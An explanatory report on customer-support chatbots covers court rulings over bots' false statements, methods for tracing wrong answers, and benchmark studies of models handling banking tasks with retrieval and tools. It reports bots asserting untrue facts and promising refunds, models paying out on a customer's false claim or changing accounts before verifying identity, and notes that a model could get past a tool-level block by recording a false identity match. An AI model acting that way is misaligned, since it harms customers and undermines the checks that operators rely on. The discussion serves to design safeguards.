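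Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. When asked about the company's two managing directors, it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine and in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds the specialist qualification, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. It is unknown whether the chatbot searched the company's pages.

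The third dispute concerned Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results and link to them. Two Munich publishers searched for one of their names together with the German word for a scam. The summary answered yes and described subscription traps and surprise invoices. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court barred Google from repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

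This case does count as evidence about retrieval, because it shows that a system can search, cite its sources and still attribute one company's facts to another, the merging error described earlier. A support bot has fewer chances to make this mistake because it searches only one company's content, but it can still mix up two products or two customers' orders.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

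The cause is uncertain in the public cases because outsiders cannot see what the bot was given. A company can see this if, with every reply, it stores the conversation, the condensed question, the passages in order, every draft, the result of each check, and the version of the articles at the time. Someone who knows the policy should first write down the correct answer. The company can then work through five questions.

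| Question | How to find out | Repair if this step failed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the correct fact in the content? | Look for it by hand in the knowledge base | Write the article, and have the bot decline the topic until it exists |
| Was it current? | Compare the article with what staff do now, and look for older copies | Correct the article, remove old copies and refresh the database |
| Did the search retrieve it? | Read the passages the model received, then the shortlist and the condensed question | Fix whichever step lost it: splitting, question rewriting, filters, search or reranking |
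| Did the model misread it? | Run the same prompt several times, then again with only the right passage | Reword an ambiguous article, change the prompt or try another model |
| Did a check run before the reply went out? | Read the stored result | Turn the check on, or add the missed error to the checker's test cases |

The order matters because no change to the prompt can supply a fact that the articles lack. But when a fact is missing, the bot should decline to answer. If Cursor's support bot, Sam, was searching the company's articles, for instance, Cursor needed to fix both the lack of an article explaining the logouts and the bot's failure to decline.

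The case of the headphones customer whose refund the warehouse refused falls under the second question, because the returns article was out of date. Rewriting the prompt would not have stopped the next customer from receiving the same promise.

In the Cursor and Aesthetify cases, the correct answer was "no". Help articles seldom mention a limit, a fee or a qualification that doesn't exist, so a company can look through its logs for yes-or-no questions that no article answers and write down the answers, including the negative ones.

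Quinn's error was different because the figure was correct but belonged to the loan. If the software that supplies figures labels each one by type, it can block any offer that doesn't match a valuation by staff. For commitments of this size, a company may prefer that an employee approve the message first.

A repair stops the error from recurring but does not help customers who have already acted on the wrong answer. The company should search past replies for the same statement and contact the people who received it. The Air Canada decision mentions an update to the bot but no search for other affected passengers.

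Complaints also need to reach someone who can act on them. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A support worker who hears of a wrong answer from a customer needs a quicker way to reach the team that runs the bot.

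### Who answers for the error in law

The tribunal treated Moffatt's complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement carelessly. The customer must also have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

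Other courts do not have to follow the decision. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The airline also defended itself poorly, relying on the terms of its tariff (its contract with passengers) without producing them and offering no evidence of how it had built or tested the bot. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a company has been careless if its thoroughly tested bot still gives a rare wrong answer.

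The need to show a loss also limits how much the decision helps other customers. Moffatt bought last-minute tickets because of the bot's answer. The headphones customer had already paid when the bot promised a refund, so under this test alone the claim might cover little more than the cost of returning the headphones. Consumer law may give that customer a separate right to a remedy if the headphones are faulty.

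According to the law firm Härting, the court in Hamm, applying German unfair competition law, also treated a chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct, so a misleading reply is the company's breach. The court issued an order to stop but did not award damages to a customer. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) sees this and a second case as early signs that judges will hold chatbots to the same standards as fixed text.

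The Munich court went further. Search engines and hosts have some legal protection for content that others wrote, but the court held that an AI summary is Google's own content. According to PPC Land, it gave three reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and people harmed by them would otherwise have no remedy. The first reason would apply to almost any bot that writes its own answers. Google says its summaries are meant to reflect what is already on the web, and in June it was preparing to appeal.

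In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders to compensate customers. Whether a business can recover the cost from its vendor depends largely on their contract.

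The CMA expects a business to test an agent before release, have people review its exchanges regularly and act quickly when something goes wrong. In its refund example, the business should check that the agent takes account of customers' legal rights, such as those over faulty goods, as well as the company's own terms. If the agent answers from articles, the articles need to cover those rights too, and a British shop's returns page may leave some out.

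### Disclaimers and source links

Air Canada's bot linked to the correct rule, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it. The tribunal rejected this because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page deserved more trust than the bot. The law firm Dentons concludes that a link to the real policy will not cure a misstatement. In Munich, a court rejected Google's argument that users should check its AI summaries themselves, even though the summaries carried an AI label and source links, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). However, that ruling protected companies named in the summaries, and a warning to readers would have done little to help them.

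A warning that the bot may be wrong is a somewhat better defence than a link, at least against a claim like Moffatt's. The tribunal found that Moffatt reasonably relied on the bot, having no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. A clear warning would give customers such a reason. The decision mentions no warning, so it did not settle how much a warning would help the company. A company that invites customers to ask its bot about refunds may also struggle to persuade a court that they should have doubted the answer.

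Under the CMA's guidance, businesses must give correct answers about prices, products and rights, and nothing in it suggests that a warning can replace accuracy. As a separate duty, they should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. An AI-written email signed "Sam" would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

New York relied on warnings more than anyone else in these cases. Visitors to MyCity had to accept the bot's limitations before using it, and the notice THE CITY quoted in 2024 warned them not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. But the bot was meant to explain legal rules, so business owners who heeded the warning had to do the research the bot was supposed to save them.

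A warning is more useful when it is limited to cases where a customer is about to spend money based on an answer. The bot can then quote the relevant sentence of the policy and offer to have a staff member confirm it. Links are still worth providing, since a passenger who opened Air Canada's page before booking would have found the correct rule. In a dispute, though, a link can count against the company, because it shows that the correct rule was already on the website when the bot gave a different one.

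## Requests that retrieved articles cannot settle

A bot that answers only from help articles can tell a customer the shop's refund rule, but it can't check when their parcel arrived or send the refund. Many support requests depend on the customer's own data or require an action, and for those the bot also needs access to the company's other systems.

### From an answer to a refund

Suppose a customer writes, "My headphones have stopped working. Can I have a refund?" The shop refunds any item within 30 days of delivery and, after that, only faulty ones. The table lists the steps in answering this request and whether program code or a language model should make each decision.

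| Step | What the bot needs | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Check who is asking | A code sent to the email address on the account | Code |
| Find the order | The order history, and a question if it shows two pairs | Model, then the customer |
| Count the days since delivery | The delivery date and today's date | Code |
| Decide whether the headphones are faulty | The customer's description and the returns article | Model, or staff if in doubt |
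| Look for an earlier refund | The payment record | Code |
| Send the money | Access to the payment system | Code, once the other steps allow it |

Software can fetch the delivery date from the shop's order system and place it in the prompt beside the retrieved passages. The model can then use "delivered 41 days ago" like a sentence from an article, and the check that compares a draft with the passages can compare it with the order too. Actions such as refunds are harder to supervise, because staff can correct a wrong sentence in the next message, but the money from a wrong refund has already left the account. A bot that repeats a refund request after a timeout may also pay the customer twice.

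The refund rule now exists in both the article and the code. If the shop extends its limit to 45 days and edits only the article, the bot will offer a refund on day 40 and the code will reject it.

### τ-Knowledge: an invented bank

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle such requests. They invented a bank with 698 documents on its products and internal procedures, and wrote 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a charge. A second language model plays the customer. The model being tested has to find the bank's rules, look up the customer's accounts and change the bank's database. A task counts as a success only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

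On average, a task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, in which the model uses software to do something such as look up an account or cancel a card. The longest task needs 33 calls. The bot starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents. The names of those 51 end in random digits that a model can't guess, so it has to find the right page before it can use one of them.

In one task, the customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank refuses a business account to anyone who has a closed account. It also requires customers to have an account at least 14 days old before they open new savings, and closing the current account before opening the new savings account would leave this customer with only a 12-day-old account. The bot has to find these rules in separate documents,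 explain them, and open both new accounts before closing either old one.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed on the first attempt, with every model set to reason at length. In the second column, the researchers put only the documents each task required in the prompt. In the third, each model searched for documents itself, using the search method that worked best for it. In the last, the prompt contained all 698 documents.

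| Model | Right documents supplied | Model searched | All documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | too long for the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 11.1% |

Having to search lowered scores, but most failures would have happened even with the right documents. Opus failed about 75 of every 100 tasks when it had to search and 60 when it was given the right documents, so perfect search would have prevented about a fifth of its failures and about a tenth of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 found only 45.5% of the text it needed, while Opus found 62.4%, yet GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher.

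Most of the failures therefore came from using the documents, which includes choosing the right tool, filling in its details and doing things in the right order. Small errors add up over a long task. If a bot had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it would complete a 9.5-step task only 37% of the time.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures. About 23% came from inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus, many bots considered only credit cards. About 14.5% came from mishandling products that affect one another, 5% from doing things in the wrong order, and 4% from misplaced trust in the customer. In one such case, a customer claimed that the bank had approved a dispute, and the bot paid out even though the system showed that the dispute was still under review.

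The researchers also ran every task four times. The best result came from GPT-5.2, which succeeded all four times on 13.4% of tasks, using a search method that gave it a 24.7% success rate on the first attempt. If every task had had the same 24.7% chance on each run, only about 0.4% would have succeeded all four times, so the successes must have been concentrated in tasks that the model could do fairly reliably. A company can look for such tasks in its own tests, then let the bot act on those types of request and send the others to staff.

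These scores don't predict a support bot's resolution rate. The researchers built the tasks around rules that interact, while many real requests need one article and one lookup. But the simulated customers wrote clearly, which made that part of the test easier than real service. Two reviewers checked that each task could be solved from its documents, and in 194 sampled conversations the simulated customer made only four mistakes serious enough to prevent success.

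The best score has doubled since March, but the best model still fails almost half of the tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company that developed the test and sells customer-service bots, reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks at the first attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark itself, and its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The two companies may have run the test differently, which could account for some of the rise from 37.4%.

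### Writing the procedures out for the model

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested whether spelling out a bank's procedures helps models apply them. They used the same 97 tasks with five cheaper models and wrote three skill files, plain-language guides that the model reads with its instructions. One covers the conditions and order of banking operations, another how to conduct the conversation, and the last how to search. Together the files total about 4,600 tokens.

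An earlier version of the study reported gains on four of the five models, but these disappeared when the researchers compared the runs task by task. Across all five models and both ways of supplying documents, the skill files turned 73 failures into successes and 71 successes into failures.

The effect of the skill files differed between the two ways of supplying documents. When the prompt contained the right documents, the models solved 36 tasks only with the files and 49 only without them. When the models had to search, those counts were 37 and 22. This difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, but the gain with searching was not significant on its own (p = 0.067), and the researchers ran each task only once per condition. They suggest that a skill file supplies information the search missed and distracts the model when nothing is missing. That explanation fits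 the figures, but more runs are needed to establish that skill files help a bot with an imperfect search.

The files had a clearer effect on individual actions. In all ten comparisons, models with the files filled in the details of database changes more accurately, by 1 to 11 percentage points. But a task typically needed eight correct changes, so an improvement of that size seldom turned a failed task into a successful one.

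Search quality mattered far more than skill files. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 52.7% of tasks when given the right documents and 14.7% when it had to search for them, a much larger drop than for any model in the original study. Lim and colleagues used a single, basic embedding model for search. A company with weak search may therefore fail more tasks because of missing documents than because of poor reasoning. It can check by manually giving its bot the right documents for a sample of failed requests.

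### Fin Tasks and Procedures

In Intercom's approach, staff write a procedure for each type of request, so the bot doesn't have to assemble one from articles. Its first product for this was Fin Tasks. Sher explains in *Fin Tasks explained* that staff write the steps in plain language, and Fin starts them when it recognises what the customer wants. For the headphones, the instructions might tell Fin to confirm the customer's identity with a one-time code sent by email, fetch the order from the shop's system, ask what went wrong, and send the refund through the payment company. A Task can also look at photographs of a damaged item, wait for another system to reply, or pass the request to staff when a step fails.

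A model interprets plain-language steps afresh each time, so it may not apply a rule the same way twice. Procedures, which Intercom says have replaced Tasks for all new work since 12 March 2026, let staff add if/else conditions and code to the written steps. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) lists checking eligibility, calculating dates and updating records as the uses for code, much the same steps that the refund table assigns to code. The model still runs the conversation. If the customer interrupts to ask how long refunds take, Fin can search the articles, answer, and return to the step it had reached.

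Staff can test a Procedure before customers use it. According to Fin, a language model plays the customer in a full conversation, and a model then gives a pass or fail against criteria that staff have set. The choice of model to play the customer can change the result. In tests by Lim and colleagues, Qwen3.5-Flash with documents supplied changed an account before checking the customer's identity in 32.0% of tasks when one model played the customer, and in 10.4% when a stronger model did. A company should therefore compare its simulated customers with real transcripts before it trusts the pass rate.

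Little public evidence shows how often Fin completes these requests. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Intercom had expected Tasks to need a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but found GPT-4.1 just as reliable, faster and cheaper. OpenAI gave no completion rate. The low scores on τ-Knowledge don't apply here, because a bot following one written procedure doesn't have to find it among 698 documents. However, someone has to write and maintain a procedure for every type of request, and a customer who wants two things at once may still run into conflicting rules.

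### Training a model on company content

Fine-tuning a model on a company's own articles is a poor alternative to searching them for details such as a refund period. The model might still give the old number after the policy changed, and its reply would have no source article to link to. The company also couldn't keep internal instructions from shoppers, since software can filter articles by audience but can't filter what a model has learned from them.

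Fine-tuning works better for behaviour that stays the same when policies change, such as deciding when to decline, when to call a human and which passages are relevant. FinRAG-12B, the banking model trained to decline, still answers from retrieved passages. Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*, reported that FinRAG-12B resolved 7.1 percentage points more customer queries than GPT-4.1 in live use, but the gain was actually over an older, smaller model. The developers compared FinRAG-12B with GPT-4.1 only offline.

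Fine-tuning also takes a lot of data. FinRAG-12B was tuned on nearly 100,000 examples and Intercom's handover model on 4 million. Most companies will do better buying a model that a vendor has tuned on support conversations and giving it their own articles.

### Putting the whole knowledge base in the prompt

A bot needs no search if its model can read every article at once. τ-Knowledge's documents total 194,562 tokens, while Intercom's search tests gave the model at most 1,500 tokens of retrieved text. Putting all of τ-Knowledge's documents in the prompt would therefore supply about 130 times as much text for each question.

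The cost depends on the model's price and on caching, in which the provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at $0.43 per million input tokens in June 2026. The table uses that price and assumes cached text costs a tenth as much. It leaves out the instructions, the conversation and the reply, which cost about the same either way.

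| What the model reads | Tokens per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 1,500 | $6.45 |
| Whole knowledge base, no caching | 194,562 | $837 |
| Whole knowledge base, cached | 194,562 | $84 |

Caching reduces the cost of the text from 130 times that of the retrieved passages to 13 times. Cached text would have to cost less than 1% of the normal price to match the passages. But a question with cached text costs under one cent, far less than the $0.99 that Fin charges for a resolution. With a model ten times as expensive, each question would cost about 8 cents with caching and about 84 cents without it, most of the $0.99.

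The saving depends on steady traffic, since providers generally keep cached text only for a limited time. If a bot gets a question only every few hours, each one may cost the full price. Requests that need actions cost more because the model processes the prompt again after each tool call. A task with ten calls to the model would cost about 84 cents uncached at Xiaomi's price, or 16 cents if all but the first call used the cache.

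For a small knowledge base on a cheap model, then, the strong objection to putting every document in the prompt is now accuracy rather than price. With all 698 documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 completed 11.9% of tasks, less than half its rate when it searched for documents. It completed only 2.2% of tasks twice in a row. Since the prompt contained every document they needed, the models probably had trouble picking out the right rule among many similar accounts and cards.

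Putting every article in the prompt suits a company with a short, consistent set of articles that every customer may read. Yelp's 370 support articles would come to about 103,000 tokens if they were as long as τ-Knowledge's documents. At the same length, Elastic's 300,000 documents would come to about 84 million tokens, far more than any of the models in these tests can read at once.

### Letting the model search repeatedly

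An average τ-Knowledge task needs 18.6 documents, which total about 5,200 tokens. A single search limited to 1,500 tokens could return only about five of them. Agentic search lets the model search any number of times, and all the search scores in τ-Knowledge come from models working this way.

Shi and colleagues compared search tools under these conditions. The models completed an average of 17.0% of tasks with keyword search, and 16.9% and 17.1% with two embedding models. Neither adding a reranker nor returning 20 documents per search instead of ten significantly increased the number of completed tasks. Fin picked its passages from one search, while these models could make up for a poor result by searching again, which may explain why Intercom's results with search models and rerankers seem to differ. The researchers expect the choice of search tool to matter more when a bot can search only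 once or a few times.

The models did somewhat better, averaging 19.2%, when they could list, search and read the documents as files through a command line. Only recent models set to reason at length benefited from this. GPT-4o did worse with the command line than with any other tool.

Stronger models also search at better times. Sierra found that weaker models tended to search once at the start and rely on those results, while GPT-5.5 searched again when the conversation changed, for example when a frustrated customer needed a different procedure. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and completed more tasks.

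Repeated searching can be too slow for a live chat. Using the command line, GPT-5.2 typically took about three minutes per reply and 26 minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 21 seconds per reply, but each task cost $4.36. Only a quarter of its tasks succeeded, so the cost per successful task was about $17.60, compared with about $1.84 for Gemini 3 Flash. These prices and speeds are from early 2026, and the costs exclude fixing failed tasks.

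Repeated searching isn't justified when one article answers the question, so a bot can reserve it for cases where the first search falls short or the customer adds something new. It is the better choice for requests that draw on several documents, especially by email, where a customer won't notice a three-minute wait.

### Fixed scripts for sensitive steps

Some steps should never depend on a model's judgment. One is checking a customer's identity before changing their account, and Lim and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing it. In the first, code controlled the whole conversation, moving the model through stages such as verification, planning and execution, and allowing only certain tools at each stage.

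With the right documents supplied, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 20.0% of tasks with the script and 46.2% without it. The script also failed to stop the model from changing accounts before checking identity, because the code sometimes misjudged which stage the conversation had reached. This happened in 4.4% of tasks with the script and 4.3% without it.

The other design enforced the rule through the tools and left the model otherwise unrestricted. If the model tried to change an account before it had recorded an identity check, the software blocked the request and returned an instruction to verify the customer. None of the 467 changes went through without a recorded check, and the model completed 49.0% of tasks, about the same as without the rule. The cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents. The researchers tested only one model, but the result should hold for others, since the block works whether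 or not the model follows the rule.

Asking a model to follow the rule is less dependable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed accounts too early in 41.7% of tasks. With the skill files, this fell to 15.6%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

In τ-Knowledge, the model itself decides whether the customer's details match, so it could get past the block by recording a false match. Having software check a one-time code, as in Fin Tasks, prevents this. For the refund, the same kind of block can compare the amount with the price paid and reject a second refund on the same order.

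Scripting the whole conversation still makes sense when the options are few and fixed. Intercom recommends its older Workflows, which offer customers buttons, for sorting and routing requests. Buttons would also suit the customer who has to choose between two pairs of headphones. When the wording carries legal risk, a company can send text that staff wrote beforehand, as Yelp does for cancellations.

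### Is retrieval a stopgap?

Support bots first needed search because models could read so little at once, but GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models can take in all of τ-Knowledge's documents. If that limit was the only reason to split, embed and rerank articles, those steps will disappear as models improve. The 2026 tests offer some support for this, since rerankers made no significant difference once a model could search repeatedly, and a command line with ordinary file-search tools beat embeddings.

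In the same tests, models that could read everything did much better when they chose what to read. Searching files from a command line is also retrieval, since the model still looks for relevant text and answers from what it finds. It may replace one particular way of searching.

The long-prompt scores come from models that later ones have surpassed, and Sierra's update tested newer models only with search tools. The newer models might do better with a full prompt, but other evidence suggests that they still struggle with long policies. HANDBOOK.md tests whether a model can follow long company policies while using tools, and the best result on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page is 52.3%, from Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark doesn't compare a full prompt with search, so it can't show which works better.

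Even if models read long prompts perfectly, companies would still need to select the text that goes into them, because software has to keep staff instructions, last year's returns policy and other customers' orders from reaching the model.
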